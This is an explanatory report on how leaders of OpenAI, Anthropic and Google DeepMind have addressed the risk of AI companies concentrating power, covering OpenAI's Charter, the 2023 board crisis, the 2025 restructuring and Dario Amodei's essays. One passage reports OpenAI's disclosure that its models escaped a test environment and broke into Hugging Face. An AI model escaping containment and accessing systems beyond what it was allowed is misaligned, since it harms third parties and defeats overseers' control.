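# What AI lab leaders have said about their own companies holding too much power

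## The worry about company power and OpenAI's written promise

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each said that companies like their own could come to hold too much power. This danger is usually called concentration of power, where a few people or organisations can decide matters for everyone else without effective checks. All three companies are AI labs, which train the most capable AI models. Sam Altman leads OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei leads Anthropic, which was founded by seven former OpenAI leaders and makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, which makes Gemini.

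A lab could gain political power through wealth. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026 (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*), and money on that scale can pay for lobbying and campaigns. Control of computing power is another route, because the strongest models need data centres that very few organisations can afford, and the owners decide who uses them. A lab can also influence its users. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT, and a company that answers so many people's questions can sway what they believe. Governments may also come to depend on a lab. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US administration unrestricted military use of its AI. The administration labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the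 Department of War (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). Anthropic was able to refuse the government, but the government was able to turn to another lab.

The leaders often treat three different worries as one. The first is that one person might control a lab and, through it, the technology. The second is that one company might get so far ahead that nobody can check it, whoever runs it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a court in 2026 that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) The third is that the few leading companies might together hold most of the power, even while they compete hard. These worries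 call for different remedies. A board that can fire its chief executive protects against control by one person but doesn't limit the company's size. Competition can stop one lab from getting too far ahead, but a market of three or four labs may still leave everyone else without a say.

### Where the promise came from

The early fear was of Google, which had bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, soon to be OpenAI's main funder, that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". His message is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule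 the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes that line from the same emails.

By September 2017 the founders had the same fear about one another. They had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise the money for enough computing power, and they were negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. In emails that OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk asked for a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly and that he expected to have a quarter of the influence on a board of perhaps sixteen people. According to OpenAI, he also demanded a majority of the equity and the job of chief executive.

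On 20 September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the co-founders, wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, so they thought it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They acknowledged that Musk had said he didn't want final control, but doubted he would still feel that way if the company succeeded.

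In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why the chief executive's title mattered so much to him, and they asked how AGI connected to his "political goals". They also admitted that they had failed to press the question of control because their own equity looked good enough. Musk called the email "the final straw" and broke off the talks.

OpenAI chose which of these messages to publish while Musk was suing it, and its commentary casts him as the one who wanted control. At the trial in Oakland in May 2026, Altman testified that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Altman also described how his co-founders asked Musk what would happen if he died while in control, and how Musk replied that control might pass to his children. OpenAI had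 already told that story in January in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Altman added that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit the same month, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The suit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission, so the verdict did not settle who ought to control AGI.

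Musk has since told the editor of *The Economist* that he backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance in AI and that the effort may have done the opposite, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

### What the Charter covers

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, the principles by which it pursues its mission. Some of the Charter's ideas appear in an email that Brockman sent Musk at the end of that January. Brockman wrote that OpenAI's "fiduciary duty should be to humanity" and that it should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison found the Charter's wording unchanged since at least March 2019.

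In the clause on power, OpenAI commits to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" so that everyone benefits, and to "avoid enabling uses" of the technology that hurt humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to use "any influence we obtain" well. The phrase sets no threshold, so the promise binds a minor lab as much as a dominant one. It also assumes that OpenAI will gain influence, and OpenAI nowhere promises to limit how much it acquires. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI justifies its growth. It expects "to marshal substantial resources" and argues that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect how AGI changes society.

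"Avoid enabling uses" concerns what people do with the technology. It clearly rules out helping a general plan a coup or helping a ruling party automate the surveillance of its opponents. The promise is fairly wide, because "enabling" covers uses by customers as well as by OpenAI's own staff. But power can also build up without any use that breaks the promise. Suppose OpenAI sold a billion people harmless help with their email and so became a company that no government could do without. A defender could reply that deploying AGI for OpenAI's own advantage is itself a "use" of AGI, and the words about the benefit of all give that reading some support. That reading is still generous, because the sentence doesn't mention OpenAI's size.

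"Unduly" is the vaguest word in the promise. It implies that some concentration of power is acceptable, but OpenAI does not say how much, whether measured by market share, computing power or the number of governments that rely on it. The Charter also does not assign any outside body to decide whether OpenAI has broken the promise.

The promise once had some legal weight. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm ranked the mission and "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" above any obligation to make a profit. That ranking bound the people who ran the company but gave the public no obvious way to enforce it. When OpenAI announced the plan that led to its 2025 restructuring, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* argued that the mission would play a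 much weaker role in the new structure. *Inside OpenAI's controversial plan to abandon its nonprofit* quotes a harsher criticism from a former employee named Markov, who called the Charter and the mission "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public." The Charter's text can't settle that charge about motive, but the 2017 emails suggest that at least two of the founders took the danger seriously in private, somewhat to their own disadvantage.

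### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. Its stated reason is that a race in the late stages of AGI development could leave no time for safety precautions.

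OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival's values were sound, whether it was careful enough and how close it had come, so it could easily decide that the condition had not been met. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can’t Fire* that the labs race mostly because they fear each other, and that each chief executive "thinks he's the safe pair of hands". If that is right, OpenAI will never consider a rival safe enough for the condition to apply.

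The promise is also an odd remedy for concentrated power, because OpenAI, one of the leading project's strongest competitors, would stop competing with it and start helping it. People who mainly fear a careless race should welcome that, but those who mainly fear one company getting far ahead of the rest might prefer that the two keep competing.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, power belongs to "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the other, people hold power in a decentralised way. Altman prefers the second and lists five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. These principles compare with the Charter as follows.

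| Subject | The Charter (2018) | The 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | OpenAI will avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | OpenAI will resist AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few" |
| Who decides | OpenAI will "actively cooperate" with research and policy institutions | Key decisions need democratic processes and should be "not just made by AI labs" |
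| A rival close to AGI | OpenAI will stop competing and start assisting | No such promise; OpenAI expects periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" |
| Duty | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | No fiduciary duty |
| OpenAI's size | It will need "substantial resources" | It is "a much larger force in the world" than a few years ago |
| Changes to the text | The Charter "will guide us" throughout AGI's development | OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why" its principles change |

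Altman's newer text is franker about the problem than the Charter, whose clause covers only uses of AI. He writes about a small handful of companies, which by any fair count includes OpenAI. He also grants that key decisions should not be made "just" by the labs, but that wording still leaves them a share, and he does not specify which decisions are key or what process would make them. In *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business*, The Decoder questioned how sharing these decisions could work while AI labs put millions into lobbying through Super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend without limit.

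The newer text makes weaker commitments. Desmarais singled out the loss of the promise to step aside. OpenAI now says only that it expects to sometimes need to work with others on serious safety or societal problems "before proceeding further", which could mean a pause but does not mean giving up the race. The mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings, which Gioino (2026) compared year by year in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, have weakened in a similar way. Most attention went to the removal of the word "safely", but the filing for 2024 also dropped the aim, present in some form since 2016, that AI's benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

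Altman's new principles neither mention the Charter nor repeal it. OpenAI's website still carried the Charter in full, including the promise to stop and assist, on 24 June 2026, two months after the principles appeared. But when OpenAI (2026) set out its public policy agenda on 3 June, it named the five new principles as the guide to its work and left the Charter out. Press coverage also treated the principles as a successor to the Charter. For example, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described Altman as rewriting the company's principles.

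### Altman's warning of August 2026

Altman returned to the subject on David Senra's podcast on 23 August 2026. Wheatley (2026) reported, in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, that Altman feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," Altman said. He also feared that AI might escape human control, and he thought this fear could itself help concentrate power. He said people who dwell on the danger "feel a need to protect the world" and end up wanting to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

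Altman named nobody in the remarks that the press quoted. Wheatley took them as "almost certainly a thinly veiled reference" to Amodei, the best-known advocate among lab leaders of stronger government powers over AI. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* repeated this reasonable guess two days later without adding evidence. The same article interpreted Altman as saying that governments should not regulate AI. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June agenda, which backed California's frontier safety law and asked Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the interview, presents a milder position, in which Altman rejects both the "accelerationist" and "safety" labels and wants to improve safety through real-world use.

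Whoever he meant, his emphasis had shifted. In April he had warned about a small group of companies, which had to include his own, but by August he was warning about people whose caution might lead them to take charge.

### Access or control

OpenAI's answer to concentrated power is to make AI widely available. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, make this argument most fully in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They argue that if only a few people can use AI, those people will pull ahead of everyone else. In their view, if AI is cheap and available to all, ordinary people also become more capable, and a society with many capable people is harder to dominate. They compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America and want to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". In the April principles, Altman similarly defends OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power as a way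 to bring the cost down.

This argument has some merit, because someone who cannot afford a lawyer or an accountant gains real bargaining power from a free assistant that can explain the law, and would be worse off if only a few approved users had the best models. Altman made the point more vividly in an April blog post, written after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* covered both the attack and the post. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring".

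But a person can use a system without having any control over it. The provider sets the price and the rules, can change the model overnight and can cut a customer off. The Decoder observed that Altman's two futures leave out a third, in which many providers compete, and that OpenAI can therefore remain the central supplier while describing itself as a force for decentralisation. *AI centralization and the One Ring* uses Altman's own image to argue that if one organisation controls the ring, everyone else "lives at their sufferance", and that this may be bad even when the organisation behaves well.

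*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes how Anthropic altered a model's behaviour without informing users, then reversed course after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the decision itself than to the fact that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". OpenAI could do the same to its customers. Altman allows for this in the 2026 principles, where he imagines periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Even if wide access keeps power spread out, the company can narrow that access when it sees fit.

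The electricity comparison has the same gap, because electric light did not give households a say over the power company. Getting a say took public regulation and, in much of rural America, customer-owned cooperatives.

Some of the doubt comes from inside OpenAI. Boaz Barak, who works there and at Harvard, wrote *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) after a discussion with Altman, though he speaks only for himself. Barak wants a decentralised future and thinks people can still choose one. But he concedes that the few parties able to afford the largest systems may capture all the economic value those systems generate, and he warns that "we may not be able to get to a decentralized future via centralized means". That warning is awkward for OpenAI, which plans to reach billions of people from its own data centres.

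A lab can give users something closer to control by releasing a model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run and modify the model on their own machines. Wheatley notes that OpenAI released two such models in 2025, while Anthropic had released none by August 2026. But OpenAI kept its most powerful models closed, so people still use those on OpenAI's terms. Altman and Pachocki seem to accept that access alone is not enough. They also call for open ecosystems, public oversight and an international organisation that could slow frontier development. Those measures would limit what OpenAI can decide for everyone else far more than a cheaper ChatGPT would.

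## Altman's 2023 remark that the board could fire him

At Bloomberg's technology summit in San Francisco on 22 June 2023, an interviewer asked Altman why anyone should trust him. "You shouldn't," he said. "No one person should be trusted here." He pointed out that he had no super-voting shares, whose extra votes let some founders control companies they mostly do not own. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important." Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* quotes those lines. In Bloomberg's recording, he also said that the board would need to be democratised over time to include all of humanity.

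The point about super-voting shares mattered less than it seemed to, because OpenAI's shareholders did not elect its board. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. The safeguard therefore depended entirely on a few directors, including Altman.

Earlier that month, in Abu Dhabi, Altman had explained why OpenAI would not sell shares to the public. He said that once it developed superintelligence, it would probably make decisions "that public market investors would view very strangely", and he did not want Wall Street to sue him over them (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). He held no equity himself, which Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, attributed to his wish to keep most of the board independent of the company.

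Together the remarks describe a real safeguard, because directors who owe investors nothing can shelve a profitable product or dismiss a successful chief executive without justifying the lost profit. But shareholders also normally help restrain a chief executive, and this structure removes that restraint. Shin read the Abu Dhabi remark as a wish to keep control, and the remark supports that reading too.

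### The dismissal and the return

By November 2023 the board had six members, because three had left that year and were not replaced. Members Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. OpenAI's stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job. Its announcement gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

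Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed it that morning, and more than 700 had by the evening. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI, and that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, signed the letter and said he regretted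 his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

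### Why the legal power was not enough

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. They controlled the nonprofit, and through it OpenAI's name, models and contracts. But they could not make the staff stay. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so 700 people could leave for Microsoft.

Microsoft also supplied the money and computing power, and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. It had pledged about $13 billion, but Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the latest $10 billion and that much of that sum took the form of cloud computing. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week, "We are below them, above them, around them." Staff had money at stake too, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

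If the directors had refused to take Altman back, they would probably have kept a company with models but few people to improve or run them. The researchers who left would have continued their work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders. For a board that wanted AGI controlled by people with no duty to investors, that was arguably worse than taking Altman back. The staff did not have to leave to get him reinstated, because the directors believed they would.

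The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about risks to humanity's future, concluded that the check had failed. Toner and McCauley wrote more broadly in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". In a podcast interview that month, Toner gave examples that the board's statement had lacked. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

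In Altman's account, a weak board made a bad decision in firing him and the company corrected it. At Davos in January 2024 he said that OpenAI had known its board was too small and lacked experience, but had neglected the problem in a hectic year. An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale partly supported him. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but also that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. OpenAI's new board commissioned the review and never published it in full, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the old directors' complaints.

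These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The directors may well have misjudged Altman, and they explained themselves badly. But if a board can fire the CEO only when the staff and the main investor agree, that power is of little use in the case Altman had in mind in Abu Dhabi, where the board does something that investors hate. Altman came close to admitting this on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024. He said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". He defended the outcome and said he still did not want super-voting control.

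The staff were arguably a check themselves, since a board opposed by nine-tenths of its own experts has some reason to back down. But those experts stood to gain financially from Altman's return, and nobody outside the company had a say.

### Who can remove him now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity, no longer controlling the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, objected, and OpenAI revised the plan. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

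The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company's board hires and fires the chief executive. If that board refused to dismiss Altman, the Foundation could replace its members with people who would.

*State of OpenAI 2026* (2026) put the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at 26%, Microsoft's at roughly 27%, and that of employees and other investors at 47%. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal and AI safety advocates that campaigned against the restructuring. If votes follow those stakes, the other owners could remove directors without the Foundation's support only if about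 nine-tenths of their shares voted together, and they still could not choose the replacements.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to OpenAI's recapitalization. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to any loss of its power over directors. It also requires the company to publish the Charter, which helps explain why the Charter stayed online after Altman wrote new principles.

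California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over its agreement with the state, whereas the Charter had no such public enforcer. The agreement still lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up the special stock, and the attorney general gets notice of that step but has no express veto.

It is also unclear whether the safety condition would cover a repeat of 2023, when the directors complained about Altman's lack of candour. The board could presumably ignore the effect on the share price if it dismissed him for misleading it about safety tests, but might have to take shareholders into account if he had misled it about his investments. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

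The board has not been opened to all of humanity, and the Foundation's existing directors still choose new ones. The closest thing to a representative of humanity is the attorney general of Delaware, who is elected by voters in a state of about a million people. Under state law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice noted that OpenAI's are "all of humanity".

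### One set of people on two boards

The Foundation's power depends on directors willing to use it against the company. In October 2025 every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who served the Foundation alone. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the role on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year, called this "the bare minimum".

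Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Under an ordinary majority vote, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need the votes of at least four of those nine to overrule the company's board. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless".

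Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the nonprofit's attempt to do so in November 2023, although the outcome of that attempt somewhat supports his argument. Kolter also gave evidence against Weissman's claim when he testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that his committee had formally requested two model delays and had met no resistance.

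Not For Private Gain (2026) found that testimony encouraging in its September update, but most of the update is more critical. It found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Two new directors run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety".

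The coalition also cited OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The coalition rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission when deciding safety matters. The incident alone doesn't establish noncompliance, because directors can fail at safety without putting profit first. The complaint about staffing seems stronger. Part-time directors who depend on the company's managers for information will struggle to know when to overrule them, and the 2023 board complained of this problem.

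OpenAI maintains that the Foundation controls the business and that both share the same mission. In May 2025, responding to a petition against its plans, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. After the Hugging Face incident, it said that Kolter's committee would oversee the investigation. Altman also defended the arrangement in September 2026, saying that OpenAI had put up with an "incredibly complicated structure" so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business", according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). He had made much the same argument in Abu Dhabi.

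The practical obstacles the board faced in 2023 have changed only in part. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider in the restructuring. Microsoft therefore probably has less leverage over the computing supply, though OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of its services. The staff can still leave, and the Foundation now has far more to lose if they do. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares and share rights worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If it dismissed Altman and the staff left, it could lose much of the money for its charitable work.

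### Going public after all

OpenAI has since moved towards the stock market listing that Altman ruled out in 2023. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the company had not decided on timing. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that current safety problems made it ill-advised.

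Altman now answers the old worry about investors by warning them in advance. In an interview published in October, he said that even after a stock market listing, "we will still have a nonprofit that governs us", and that if putting the mission first made the shares fall, they would fall. He also confirmed that he held no direct equity and called that a mistake. He said people found it strange and that it had become a "big trust-destroying thing". Dina (2026) reported these remarks in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*. Asked whether he did the job for power, Altman replied that this "would be closer to true".

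The special stock should remain in force after a listing, and the Foundation would not need to keep its 26% to use it. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) warned investors that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. Their coalition asked the regulator to make OpenAI disclose such risks. The arrangement that troubles investors is close to what Altman promised in 2023, a board that shareholders cannot capture. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the powers of the Foundation and its safety committee will continue after a listing.

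OpenAI has not disclosed what voting power Altman would have if the company went public. He owns no direct equity and has almost no shareholder votes today, so his 2023 statement about super-voting shares still holds. A future grant of stock could change that, but under the agreement with the California Department of Justice, the company generally needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors. Altman could not gain a founder's control of the board without the consent of the Foundation, where he is one of the 11 directors.

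## Amodei's essays and who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders hold the kind of voting control that Altman stressed he did not have. Amodei, one of the founders, has written at length about the danger of AI companies gaining too much power, and he treats that danger more seriously in his 2026 essays than he did in 2024.

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how much good "powerful AI" could do. He uses the term for AI that beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". While explaining why he had said so little about the benefits before, he wrote that it was dangerous to view companies as "unilaterally shaping the world". He was objecting to AI leaders who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and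 he did not ask whether a company might gain that much power.

His main political fear was authoritarian states, because he expected AI to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei noted that the strategy would require close cooperation between governments and private AI companies. It would probably make the labs more powerful, since the coalition's lead would depend on theirs, but he proposed no check on that power.

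### Who might seize power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei ranked four groups that might use powerful AI to seize power, from most to least severe threat, and put AI companies fourth. The Chinese Communist Party came first, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses the technology. Democracies with strong AI came second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but Amodei feared that AI could bypass those safeguards because it needs so few people to operate it. Undemocratic states with large data centres came third, since they could seize the machines on their soil but could not develop leading models themselves.

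Amodei listed AI companies last, admitting that this was "somewhat awkward to say" for someone who runs one. He included them because they control large data centres, train the best models, know most about how to use them and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people every day. He ranked them below governments because they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". He wrote that much of what a lab would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal, or at least "exceedingly suspicious". But he thought a lab could use its products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base", and he wanted the public to watch for it.

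The ranking is reasonable for now, because a government with police and an army can take over a lab's data centres and a lab cannot do the reverse. It looks weaker if AI progress speeds up as Amodei expects. He warned of a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leader becomes hard to catch. He concluded that no authoritarian country should gain this advantage first. But the labs run this process, and in the same essay he wrote that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code and might be one or two years from building its own successor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing to go public that "closing the loop" in this way is its core business plan. A company may therefore be the first to gain the advantage Amodei fears, and the law will restrain that company only if the government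 is still willing and able to enforce it.

Amodei did not think that company boards would solve the problem. Ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, and he considered it "unlikely to be up to the task of governing AI companies". He suggested that companies might publicly promise not to do certain things, and gave three examples:

- building or stockpiling military hardware privately
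- letting single individuals use large amounts of computing power "in unaccountable ways"
- using their AI products as propaganda to turn public opinion in their favour

The point about computing power is the least obvious of these and perhaps the most important. A chief executive who wants to do something outrageous today needs hundreds of employees to go along with it, and they can refuse or leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Someone with private use of a million capable AI workers would need far fewer people. Amodei made the same argument about dictators, who have always depended on people willing to carry out their orders. But he wrote only that there "may also be value" in such promises, and he did not make them on Anthropic's behalf in that essay.

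### Wealth and the loss of leverage

Amodei also worried that people could gain power less visibly, through wealth. John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of the Gilded Age, had a fortune equal to about 2% of US GDP. A similar share today would be about $600 billion, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. The ratio can still be used to compare the very rich of different periods, although Amodei acknowledged that a fortune is a stock and GDP is a yearly flow, so it does not mean that Rockefeller owned 2% of the country.

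He then estimated how much further this could go. He imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build on their products taking in about $3 trillion a year. The figure starts from the value of all labour, which he put at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied a quarter of that labour and charged a fifth of what humans cost would earn 60 × 0.25 × 0.2, or $3 trillion. He valued the companies at about $30 trillion, ten times their revenue. A 5% stake would be worth $1.5 trillion, and Amodei expected some personal fortunes to reach well into the trillions.

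This is a rough sketch, and competition could easily make it wrong. If several labs offered similar models, they might have to charge much less than a fifth of a human wage, which would make their owners less rich. But the workers they replaced would find it no easier to get other jobs, and Amodei's argument about democracy depends as much on people having jobs as on how rich the owners become.

In his view, democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. Governments need people to work and pay taxes, and people who are needed can strike, emigrate or otherwise make themselves hard to ignore. If AI did most of the work, those threats would lose much of their force. A small group with enormous wealth could still fund campaigns and decide where to invest, so it might effectively control policy even though everyone else kept the vote. Oil-rich states are a partial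 parallel. A government funded by oil needs little from its citizens, and many such governments are autocratic, though Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Amodei worried that this was already starting. Spending on data centres accounted for a substantial part of US economic growth, which tied the government's interests to those of the technology companies. He thought this explained why the companies were reluctant to criticise the government and why the government opposed regulating AI. He wanted progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies, and he urged companies to argue about policy without forming political alliances. As evidence that a company could do this and still prosper, he noted that Anthropic had publicly disagreed with the administration for a year while its valuation grew more than sixfold. Not long afterwards, however, the administration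 labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

He also called for a revival of philanthropy, writing that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". All of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

### Checks on companies and governments

In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said that power was becoming concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". If he is right, a lab could end up with too much power without anyone planning it, and promises not to stockpile weapons or spread propaganda would do little to prevent that.

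By June Amodei was discussing companies and governments as parallel dangers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed out that companies have at times captured the state or come to resemble one. One of his examples was the East India Company, a British trading firm that came to rule much of India with its own army. He worried that AI would soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wanted checks and balances on both.

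For governments, he suggested banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, stopping agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance, and giving anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's own. For companies, he relied mainly on regulation modelled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models, and the government could block those that posed unacceptable risks.

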